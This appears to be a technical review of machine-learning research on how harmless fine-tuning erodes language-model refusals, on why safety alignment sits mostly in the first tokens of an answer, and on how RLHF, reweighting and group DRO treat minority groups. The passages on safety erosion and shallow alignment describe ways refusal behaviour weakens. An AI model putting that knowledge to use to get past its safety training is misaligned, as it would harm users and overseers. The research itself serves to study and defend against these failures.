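Harmless examples with large gradients appear to damage a model's safety more than other harmless examples do. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measured the length of each Dolly example's gradient and fine-tuned models on 3,000 examples at a time. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct gave unsafe answers to 2.1% of harmful requests. This rose to 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, 12.7% after training on random examples, and 5.8% after training on examples with gradients of about median length. The pattern was the same for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

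The examples with the largest gradients were mostly short-answer tasks, such as classification. Their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for the median group. The models normally gave long answers, so training them to give short ones required large changes. Bach and colleagues suggest that these changes partly reverse earlier safety training.

Gradient clipping did little to stop fine-tuning from making Qwen less safe. When Bach and colleagues fine-tuned the model on four datasets in turn, it gave unsafe answers to an average of 36.7% of harmful requests. Tighter clipping lowered this only to 31.2%, whereas training on examples with moderate gradients lowered it to 10.2%. They point out that with clipping, the model still trains on the examples that make it less safe. AdamW may also have offset much of the clipping by rescaling its steps.

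These findings also concern forgetting, and they don't isolate the effect of noise, because removing examples with large gradients changes the average gradient as well as reducing the variance. The remedy would also be unsafe for a dataset that contains rare refusals. If the model currently answers the painkiller message, the refusal probably has a large gradient, and such a filter might discard it. The method that Zhang and colleagues propose would tend to keep the refusal because of that large gradient.

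The way the damage was measured may also be flawed. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned models on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Some of the models then answered harmful requests with a single letter or word. Llama Guard 3, an automated safety judge, labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe.

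Bach and colleagues used the same judge, and their most damaging examples taught the model to answer briefly, so part of the reported loss of safety could be a failure to answer coherently. They found other signs of change, such as predictions closer to those of the model before instruction training, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that safety often got worse in the first two passes through the data and then improved, so the conclusion can depend on when researchers stop training.

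### Why the end of a refusal teaches less

A model may also learn one part of a safety example much better than another. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, a 2024 paper, found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Just raising the chance that a model without safety training begins with a refusal could make it about as safe as a safety-trained one. But if an answer starts in some other way, the model may go on to provide the harmful information.

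Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, compared the predictions of Llama 3.1 8B before and after safety training. On harmful requests, the KL divergence between them fell from about 1.8 near the start of the answer to about 0.5 later on. The researchers attribute this decline to weaker gradients at later positions. The decline fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two models might simply agree on how to finish a sentence.

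*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a clearer reason for the weak signal. The rest of a refusal is easy to predict once it has begun, so it provides little to learn from. As Yang and colleagues showed for reinforcement learning, a token's gradient is roughly proportional to one minus its probability. Suppose a model gives "Sorry" a probability of 1% at the start of an answer, and then gives each later word of the apology 99%. The gradient from "Sorry" is then about 99 times as large as the gradient from each later word.

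This is a problem of incomplete learning, and the explanation doesn't involve gradient noise. Larger batches would not change the ratio between the two gradients. Changing the order of training examples may help, since *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports nearly three times as much suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100.

The more serious problem with the painkiller refusal is missing examples. If every refusal in the training set begins at the first word, none shows the chatbot how to stop after it has started to explain the maximum dose. With no examples, that situation contributes no gradient of its own at any batch size, so the chatbot can handle it only by generalizing from other examples.

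## Minority preferences in reward models

Developers also train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. This training can erase a minority's preferences even with perfect optimization and no gradient noise, because the objective favours the majority. Noise or a weak signal could still matter in a narrower case, where the model can identify which group a user belongs to but was trained on few examples from that group.

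### From votes to scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$. The usual version, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that the probability of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If 80% of people prefer A to B, the loss is lowest when $e^{r_A-r_B} = 0.8/0.2 = 4$. The other 20% therefore still affect the reward model, because their votes keep the gap between the scores small.

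Developers then train the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. The objective is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - b\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the language model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far its probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $b$ is the strength of the penalty. The best possible model multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r/b}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. With an 80% majority, its odds are

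$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times 4^{1/b}$$

### How 80% becomes 99.9999%

If the reference model is indifferent between the two answers, the ideal model gives the majority's answer this often:

| Penalty strength $b$ | 51% of people prefer A | 80% of people prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 99.9999% |
| 0.01 | 98% | over 99.9999% |

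Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell proved this result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) and noted that developers typically choose a penalty between 0.01 and 0.1. The result also holds for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) had already pointed out that with no penalty, the ideal model gives only the majority's answer.

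Larger batches would not help, because full-batch training has the same optimum. Real training may stop short of that optimum, which would leave the minority's answer with slightly more probability. The reference model also does little to preserve that answer, because at $b = 0.1$ it would have to favour B by about a million to one for the trained model to give both answers equal probability.

### Separating variety from caution

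Setting $b$ to 1 would preserve the 80–20 split, but only if the reference model started out indifferent. A strong penalty also preserves whatever the reference model already favoured. Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into two parts. One rewards variety in the model's answers, with strength $a$, and the other keeps the answers close to what the reference model considers likely, with strength $b$. In this method, Soft Preference Learning, the ideal odds become

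$$\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right)^{b/a} \times 4^{1/a}$$

The table shows how often the ideal model gives answer A when 80% of people prefer it.

| Method | Indifferent reference model | Reference model favours B 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary penalty, $b=1$ | 80% | 4% |
| Ordinary penalty, $b=0.1$ | 99.9999% | 99.99% |
| Soft Preference Learning, $a=1$, $b=0.1$ | 80% | 72% |

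Slocum and colleagues tested Soft Preference Learning on Mistral-7B, an open language model. They compared it with DPO at a higher sampling temperature, which adds variety by making unlikely tokens more probable. Soft Preference Learning gave a better tradeoff between variety and quality on all nine pairs of measures. Quality still fell when $a$ was large, so the best setting was below full proportionality. The experiments measured how varied the answers were but did not test whether people with minority preferences liked them better.

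Proportional answers satisfy fewer people on average. If a model always gives A, it satisfies 80% of people. If it gives A 80% of the time, regardless of who is asking, it satisfies only $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$. The screen-reader user would still get a plain answer only once in 10,000 requests, so that user needs a model that can tell who is asking.

### Averaging groups that disagree

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters in three groups that wanted concise, detailed or technical answers. The raters made 971 comparisons. A single reward model trained on comparisons from three-quarters of the raters was 46.9% accurate on comparisons from the remaining raters. When the researchers sorted the comparisons into three clusters and trained a separate reward model on each, accuracy rose to 67.9%. The two worst-served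 groups gained 28 and 33 points, and the best-served group gained 7.

The paper calls the setting noise-free, by which it means free of rater errors, not gradient noise. Even that isn't quite accurate, because the simulated raters were only 80% to 85% consistent. The reward model was a logistic regression, whose loss has no false minima where training could get stuck, so poor optimization probably doesn't explain the failure.

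The study is weaker evidence about minorities because each group had 20 raters, although the paper calls one group the majority. The single model also did worse than a coin toss overall, which suggests that it had trouble predicting anyone's choices, not just those of an outvoted group.

Similar caution applies to *No Preference Left Behind* (2024), which tracked DPO training on two small language models. The margin by which the model favoured the majority's chosen answers grew, while the margin for the minority's choices became more negative. If both groups judge the same pair of answers and nothing in the prompt distinguishes the groups, one margin can rise only if the other falls. In that case, the DPO objective would produce this pattern even without gradient noise.

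### Separate reward models need enough data

Training a separate reward model for each group keeps the majority's comparisons from outweighing a minority's, but the minority may supply too few comparisons to train its own model well. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, examined this problem in MaxMin-RLHF, a method that trains one reward model per group and then optimizes the language model for whichever group has the lowest expected reward. In their analysis, the upper limit on the error of a group's reward model is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons from that group. A group that supplies 1% of the comparisons therefore has a limit about ten times as high as it would if it supplied all of them.

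This is not gradient noise. It comes from having a small dataset, and full-batch training on the same comparisons would leave it unchanged.

Their alternative learns a set of traits from everyone's comparisons and only the weight of each trait from the group's own. In symbols, the reward for group $u$ is

$$r_u(x,y) = \langle \phi(x,y),\, B w_u\rangle$$

where $\phi$ represents the prompt and answer, $B$ contains the shared traits and $w_u$ the group's weights. In a film-review task, the majority wanted short text and the minority wanted text that was short and positive. In a mathematics task, the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted elaborate, step-by-step ones, though both also valued correct answers. These are the minority's average scores:

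| Minority share | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared traits | Mathematics, separate models | Mathematics, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not given | not given | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Using the true preferences instead of learned reward models gave scores of 0.81 for reviews and about 0.41 for mathematics. Sharing helped most when the minority was small. In mathematics, separate models did better once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because the groups had little in common and the minority by then had enough data. The separate models' mathematics scores don't rise steadily with the minority's share, so small differences in the mathematics scores may not mean much.

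As Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge, the method assumes that developers know which group each rater belongs to, or can work it out by clustering.

### Normalizing rewards by group

Another proposal changes the reinforcement learning stage. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, subtracts the average reward for answers to the same prompt from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, argue that this normalization favours dominant preferences. Their version, P-GRPO, instead uses the average and standard deviation of all past rewards for users with similar preferences.

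They illustrate the problem with three equally common groups, whose answers earn a reward of 1 in 10%, 50% and 90% of cases and 0 otherwise. After GRPO's normalization, the average size of the learning signal is

$$2\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$$

where $\rho$ is the success rate. This gives 0.6, 1.0 and 0.6, so the middle group has the most influence even though no group is rare. However, P-GRPO would give the same figures if every prompt within a group had the same success rate. Ordinary GRPO already compares answers written for the same user, so P-GRPO mainly changes how much influence each prompt has.

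The experimental results are modest. On the task of predicting which film a person would watch next, P-GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 71.9% to 75.7% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 12.5 to 11.3 points. Elsewhere, the paper gives 63.8% and 65.8% for what appears to be the same comparison, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

One variant normalized rewards separately for each group but used only the current batch, and it reached 73.7% accuracy. Wang, Peters and colleagues attribute its lower accuracy to batches that contain too few examples from rare groups to estimate the spread of their rewards. If they are right, sampling noise did harm through normalization, much as it did in Francazi and colleagues' experiments on rare image classes. But the gap between groups was 11.2 points, no wider than with P-GRPO, so rare groups did not clearly suffer more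 than others.

### When the model knows who is asking

If the prompt mentions a screen reader, one model could satisfy both groups, and the majority's votes would no longer determine the answer. Poor results for the minority could then come from training rather than from the objective's optimal solution.

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (*PAFO*, 2026) come closest to testing this. They trained reward models that take a user's identity and past choices as input. In one dataset, DSP, three preference types were rare, each held by 5% of users. In the other, Personal-LLM, the minority was the 15% of users whose preferences had the least support among other users. The table shows how accurately the models predicted users' choices.

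| Training | DSP, rare types | DSP, common types | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No user information | 31% | 79% | 57% | 88% |
| With user information | 70% | 78% | 70% | 89% |
| With user information, minority upweighted | 73% | 76% | 73% | 90% |
| With user information, then minority data only | 83% | 49% | 87% | 74% |
| PAFO | 74% | 79% | 75% | 91% |

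User information helped by far the most on DSP, where it raised accuracy on rare types by 38 points with almost no loss on common ones. Most of the original failure on DSP therefore came from the lack of that information. User information did not always help, however, as two other personalized methods left accuracy on rare types at 31% and 34%.

Extra training on minority data raised minority accuracy by another 13 points on DSP and 16 on Personal-LLM, so joint training had left some minority preferences unlearned. These gains probably overstate what one model could achieve for both groups, because a model trained only on the minority can stop distinguishing between users. Majority accuracy collapsed, which suggests that this happened. PAFO trains a specialist model for each group, then trains a single model to match the relevant specialist's score gap between the two responses in each comparison.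 It recovered 37% of the gain on DSP and 29% on Personal-LLM without reducing majority accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues blame the average loss, in which common preferences provide more frequent and consistent gradients. The modest gains from upweighting fit this explanation, because upweighting strengthens the minority's signal without making it less noisy. Small groups may also have needed longer training, as Bachoc and colleagues found in classification. But nobody varied the batch size at a fixed number of steps, so these results don't rule out that gradient noise contributed.

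Other evidence suggests that small groups don't always fare worse. *P-GenRM* (2026) tested a personalized reward model on user groups with between 18 and 930 examples. Its accuracy was 65.2% when every group counted equally and 65.3% when every example did. But the standard error for a group of 18 examples is about 11 points, so a problem in one of the smallest groups would be hard to detect.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, trained a two-billion-parameter model on survey answers from five countries, with the group's name in the prompt. The model apparently performed worst for Egypt and Japan, although Japan had the most data. It was already worse at predicting these groups' answers before preference training. In simulations, weighting groups by the inverse of their size solved most of the problem when the groups differed only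 in size, but was not enough when some groups' preferences were also harder to learn.

A reward model fine-tuned on one country's preferences can still get wrong the preferences that distinguish that country. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a general reward model separately on comparisons from seven countries. Average accuracy was 62% on all of a country's comparisons but only 27% on those where its raters disagreed with the general model. Training only on these disagreements raised accuracy on them to 63% but lowered overall accuracy to 47%. The improvement doesn't necessarily reflect cultural knowledge, since a model could score perfectly on the disagreements by always choosing the opposite of the general model.

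### Minority views and mistaken votes

Some apparent minority preferences are errors, and a method that amplifies minority preferences will amplify those errors too. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), a study of image generators, simulated minority preferences by flipping labels at random. Flipping 30% of the labels made the average score from one automated judge negative. The paper acknowledges that real minority preferences are not random flips, so the experiment mostly shows that labeling errors do harm.

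Slocum and colleagues accept that favouring the majority can be useful when votes are unreliable. In the dataset they used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement may be random error, which a majority vote would remove.

Oh and colleagues go further and argue that the more strongly a vote contradicts the general reward model, the more likely it is to be a mistake. Their method gives such votes less weight. This would be risky for the screen-reader preference. If the general model gave the plain answer a one-in-10,000 chance of winning, their formula at its simplest setting would multiply the weight of a vote for that answer by 1/9,999.

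Tracking who cast each vote is a better way to separate errors from real preferences. Suppose one rater in 10,000 always prefers plain sentences, and everyone else prefers tables but clicks the wrong button 1% of the time. A single vote for plain sentences then has about a 1% chance of reflecting a real preference. If the same rater votes for plain sentences in two out of two comparisons, the chance is about 50%, and after three out of three it is 99%.

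Better data would not settle whose preferences should win when they conflict. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that every rule for combining preferences involves a value choice. It cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Gârbacea concedes that the theorem doesn't apply directly to reward models, which use numerical scores instead of rankings, but the 80–20 case supports the broader point. Always giving A satisfies the most people, answering in proportion gives the minority its preferred answer some of the time, and a rule that protects the worst-off group might split the answers evenly.

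Gârbacea would avoid much of this conflict by adapting answers to each user while keeping the same safety limits for everyone. A chatbot could write plain sentences for the screen-reader user, but users' preferences would not affect when it withholds a maximum dose.

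## Reweighting, resampling and subgroup fairness

Developers who want a model to learn more from rare examples usually either reweight them, multiplying their loss by some factor, or resample them, drawing them more often. Both can produce the same average gradient, but reweighting makes the gradient noisier. Comparing the two therefore tests whether noise alone can harm an underrepresented group.

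### Same average, different noise

An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why Resampling Outperforms Reweighting for Correcting Sampling Bias with Stochastic Gradients*, studied training data that contain two groups in different proportions from the population. If the second group makes up 60% of the population but only 10% of the data, reweighting multiplies the loss of its examples by 0.6/0.1 = 6 and the loss of the others by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. Resampling leaves the losses unchanged and draws from the second group 60% of the time. Both methods give an average gradient of $0.4g_1 + 0.6g_2$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the two groups' gradients.

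The variance is different. Let $a_i$ be a group's true share and $f_i$ its share of the data. The group adds $a_i\|g_i\|^2$ to the mean squared gradient under resampling, and

$$\frac{a_i^2}{f_i}\,\|g_i\|^2$$

under reweighting. For the second group, the coefficients are 0.6 and 3.6.

An and colleagues show what this can do in a model with one parameter, $\theta$. Examples from the first group have a gradient only when $\theta$ is negative, and they pull $\theta$ towards −1. Examples from the second group have a gradient only when $\theta$ is positive, and they pull $\theta$ towards 1. The average loss is lowest at 1 because the second group is really larger. Each step uses a single example and a learning rate of 0.5.

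Suppose $\theta$ is close to 1. Under reweighting, nine draws in ten come from the first group and do nothing. The tenth has a weight of 6, so it moves $\theta$ by three times its distance from 1, and $\theta$ lands twice as far away on the other side. On average, each step multiplies the squared distance by

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-2)^2 = 1.30$$

Under resampling, six draws in ten halve the distance, which gives $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.5^2 = 0.55$. A minimum is stable if this number is at most 1. The same calculation covers the wrong minimum and two other ways of training:

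| Training | Stability number at 1 (correct) | Stability number at −1 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with resampling | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| SGD with reweighting | 1.30 | 0.64 |
| Full-batch training with reweighting | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| SGD with no correction | 0.93 | 0.33 |

With reweighting, a run that starts at $\theta = 1.1$ needs only five draws from the second group for $\theta$ to jump past zero. After that, only the first group's examples have a gradient, and $\theta$ settles at −1 and stays there. Under full-batch training on the same weighted loss, $\theta$ stays at 1, so noise alone moves the model away from the solution that serves the undersampled group.

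Uncorrected SGD would also stay at 1 if it started nearby. The noise is harmful here only because reweighting amplifies it, much as per-class normalization did in Francazi and colleagues' experiments.

In this example the problem is easy to fix. A learning rate below one third makes the correct minimum stable, and so does a batch of two examples, which lowers the stability number to 0.90. The problem would be harder to fix for the painkiller refusal. To give refusals half the total weight when they make up one example in 10,000, a developer would have to multiply their loss by 5,000. With batches of 256 in the same kind of model, the highest stable learning rate would then be about 40 times lower than with resampling.

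A low learning rate doesn't always help either. In a second example with a learning rate of 0.12, reweighted SGD started near the correct minimum and moved to the wrong one, while resampled SGD stayed near the correct one. Under reweighting, the noise variance was about 180 times as high around the correct minimum as around the wrong one. This is the drift towards low noise that Wentworth derived. Here it works against an underrepresented group, but again only because reweighting made the noise so uneven.

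An and colleagues found a similar ranking on real data. They trained a small network to predict which bank customers would take out a deposit. About one in nine did. The network ranked a random customer who took out a deposit above a random one who didn't 92.8% of the time with no correction, 93.1% with reweighting and 95.2% with resampling. On house prices, resampling cut the mean squared error by 23%, and reweighting by 10% to 13%. But resampling by repeating rare examples makes the dataset larger. If the repeats made the two classes of bank customer equal in size, the resampled network took about 77% more training steps in the same five passes through the data, which could explain some of its advantage.

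### How shortcuts fail a minority

Research on subgroup fairness usually concerns groups for which a shortcut fails. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer for most of the training data but has no real connection to that answer. In Waterbirds, the bird dataset described earlier, the background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images, so a network can get those images right without learning anything about birds. As it fits them, their gradients shrink. That leaves about 240 exceptions from which it could learn the difference, but it can memorize them instead. For the painkiller chatbot, the shortcut would be to answer every question about doses.

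*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) studied Waterbirds and two larger datasets. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to identify blond hair, and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" in the second sentence usually signal a contradiction, but in 1,521 of 206,175 examples the second sentence contains such a word and still follows from the first.

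With ordinary training, the networks correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group. On new examples, their worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the subgroup for which the model does worst) was only 60% on Waterbirds, 41% on CelebA and 66% on MultiNLI. SGD therefore easily fit the rare examples, but the networks failed to generalize from them, which is a different problem from the one attributed to gradient noise.

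### Training for the worst-off group

Sagawa and colleagues trained networks with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta)$$

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step, it raises the weights of groups with high losses, rescales all the weights so they add up to 1, and multiplies each example's gradient by its group's weight. This adds less than 5% to the running time.

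Group DRO helped little unless combined with unusually strong regularization, either a large penalty on the size of the parameters (an L2 penalty) or a short training run. The table shows worst-group accuracy on new examples.

| Dataset | Regularization | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
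| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so changing the group weights has almost no effect. Regularization prevents this perfect fit, so lowering the loss in one group can raise it in another. Ordinary training then leaves small groups with high loss, which group DRO helps prevent.

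Even with group DRO, small groups lost more accuracy than large ones between training and test, as they did in the experiment by You and colleagues. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant they tuned. The added term makes the algorithm fit small groups more closely. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

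Sampling equally from every group is simpler than group DRO and came close to matching it on the image datasets. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI it scored 64.8%, slightly worse than ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that equal sampling overemphasized the rarest group at the expense of the others. They also prove that when the loss is not convex, there may be no set of fixed weights that protects the worst-off group as well as group DRO can.

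Like the balanced batches that Francazi and colleagues tested, these methods change both the signal and the noise, so their success doesn't show which of the two caused the original failure.

### Why reweighting wears off

Weights can also lose their effect as training continues. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) tested weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256 on various networks and datasets. The weights changed the networks substantially early in training, but most made no detectable difference after enough training.

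The usual logarithmic loss explains why. Once a network classifies an example correctly by a wide margin $m$, the loss is approximately $e^{-m}$. Multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln w)}$$

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as lowering the example's margin by 5.5. A network that can classify all its training data correctly can keep lowering the loss by increasing every margin without limit, so a fixed difference of 5.5 eventually becomes negligible. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) analyses linear models on data of this kind and finds that the weights affect how fast training converges. Repeating rare examples has the same limitation, according to *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025).

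In the 2018 experiments, an L2 penalty restored some of the weights' effect, presumably because it stops the margins from growing. Dropout, another common regularizer, did not. The L2 result matches the need for strong regularization in group DRO.

*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) examines the early benefit of reweighting in a small network trained on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with ten. With ordinary training, the network had learned to tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits apart only at step 183. With reweighting, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

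Their theory reproduces this order without any gradient noise. In a simplified two-layer network, if common classes are $R$ times as large as rare ones, the rare classes take about $\sqrt{R}$ times as long to learn. The delay grows with $\sqrt{R}$ rather than $R$ because class size affects only one layer. In the other, each example has its own adjustable representation, which learns at the same speed however common the class is. At a ratio of 10,000 to one, the delay is 100-fold, and giving rare examples a weight of 100 is enough to remove it. Given enough time, the network reaches the same solution with or without the weights.

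So giving the painkiller refusal more weight would probably help a model learn it sooner, especially if training is short. The benefit might not last in a long fine-tuning run on a small dataset that the model can fit completely. A model is less likely to fit its data completely during pretraining.

### Learned but unused

A network that performs poorly on a minority group may still have learned the features it needs to classify that group correctly. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with standard training. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the usual test images and 93.7% on images of birds against a plain grey background. When they removed all minority-group examples from the training data, worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the usual images and 94% on the grey ones.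 The network could recognize the birds nearly as well as one trained on birds alone, but the background in the usual images overrode that information.

Their remedy replaces only the trained network's last layer, which combines the features into an answer. They fitted the new layer to a small set of examples the network had not seen, with equal numbers from each group. The table compares worst-group accuracy on four datasets, including CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments that may mention religion, race or gender.

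| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that noise had kept the networks from learning the relevant features, since retraining one layer could not have recovered missing features. But the networks had already been trained on other large datasets and may have learned useful features there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with an easy digit above a harder picture. When the digit predicted the label in 95% or 99% of cases, a new last layer could extract the harder feature almost perfectly. When the digit always predicted the label and the picture was a car or a truck, the new layer could not extract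 that feature reliably. A network may therefore need at least a few examples in which the easy feature fails to predict the label in order to learn a difficult one.

Examples that the network trained on work less well for fitting the last layer. This is probably because the network has memorized the exceptions among them, so these examples no longer show which features generalize.

The last layer is also small enough for weights to matter. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derived the weight that equalizes the error of two classes in a simple model. If the rare class has a share $\pi$ and there are $\delta$ features for every retraining example, the weight is

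$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta}$$

The first term, the ratio of the class sizes, is the usual choice of weight. When the rare class makes up 20% of the examples and there is one feature for every five examples, the usual weight is 4, but the correct one is 7. In one such case, the formulas give an error of 5.5% for both classes with the correct weight, and 9.1% if the developer instead discards common examples until the classes are the same size.

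The formula works only if $\delta$ is below $2\pi$, so the number of rare examples must exceed half the number of features. Otherwise, no weight can equalize the errors. The last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so more than 1,024 rare examples would be needed. Real features overlap, which lowers the requirement, and Kirichenko and colleagues succeeded with fewer examples than features by adding a penalty that drops irrelevant features. But two painkiller refusals would almost certainly be too few.

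Nobody has shown that the same fix works for refusals. A language model may well detect a hint of self-harm and then give it too little weight, but its last layer scores possible next tokens, not the options of answering and refusing.

### Theories of majority and minority groups

Several theoretical papers examine why SGD favours the shortcut, and they mostly attribute it to the average gradient. *Complexity Matters* (2024) shows that once part of a network has learned the shortcut, the gradient for the real feature shrinks in the rest of the network. The shortcut then persists even after the network has learned the real feature.

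*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows this process from start to finish in a two-layer network. The real feature is whether two inputs agree, which determines the correct label, so neither input is informative by itself. A third input, the shortcut, gives the right label for all examples except a minority with share $\lambda$. Both features start to grow exponentially, but the shortcut has a large head start. As the network becomes confident about the majority, those examples contribute less and less gradient, and growth of the real feature almost stops. If the minority's share is small enough relative to the number of inputs, accuracy approaches 100% for the majority and zero for the minority. This happens even with enough data for the network to learn the real feature if there were no shortcut.

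Gradient noise plays no part in the explanation. The proof requires large batches precisely to keep noise from interfering.

In simulations with larger minorities, the network did eventually learn the real feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar explain this with a simplified single-neuron model, in which the real feature grows at a rate of

$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

This rate is about 215 times lower for a minority of one in 10,000 than for a minority of one in ten. The slowdown is severe, but less than proportional to the 1,000-fold drop in the minority's share.

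A group's share of the training data is one of several factors that affect how well a classifier does on it. *Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) solves the equations for a linear classifier trained by SGD on two groups, and shows that the favoured group can change twice during training. At first, the classifier does better on the group whose labels a shortcut predicts best. Next, it favours the group whose inputs vary more, because those inputs produce larger gradients. A group's share becomes important only late in training, and the final advantage goes to the group with the larger product of share and standard deviation.

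One of these reversals occurred in a neural network trained to detect rotated digits. One group made up 10% of the images, but its pixel values were five times as large. The network learned that group faster at first, but the other group later overtook it. The rule predicts this, since $0.1 \times 5$ is less than $0.9 \times 1$. A developer who checked subgroup accuracy early in training would have expected the wrong group to end up behind.

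Jain and colleagues also prove that as the number of inputs grows, the random path of SGD approaches a fixed curve. The shifts in which group is favoured therefore don't depend on chance draws. Too high a learning rate can still disrupt learning in one or both groups.

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports experiments in which higher learning rates made networks more robust to shortcuts. This held across several datasets and types of network, including cases where the shortcuts were rare or hidden. The result points against a simple version of the noise account, in which a higher learning rate should make shortcuts worse for minorities because it strengthens the drift towards low noise. But changing the learning rate affects much more than noise, so the result doesn't show that noise helps minorities.

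### What the remedies cost

The most obvious risk of resampling is overfitting to repeated examples. If a dataset of a million messages contains 100 painkiller refusals and a developer wants refusals to make up 10% of all draws, the developer must draw each refusal about 1,100 times as often as each ordinary message. The model may then memorize the wording of those 100 messages. Reweighting carries the same risk, since a large weight has the same average effect as many repeats.

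Label errors may be worse. Suppose annotators wrongly mark one in 1,000 ordinary messages as needing a refusal. The dataset then contains about 1,000 mistaken refusals and 100 real ones, and any method that gives more weight to refusals amplifies both. Group DRO could add to the problem because mislabelled examples are hard to fit, so they keep a group's loss high and raise its weight.

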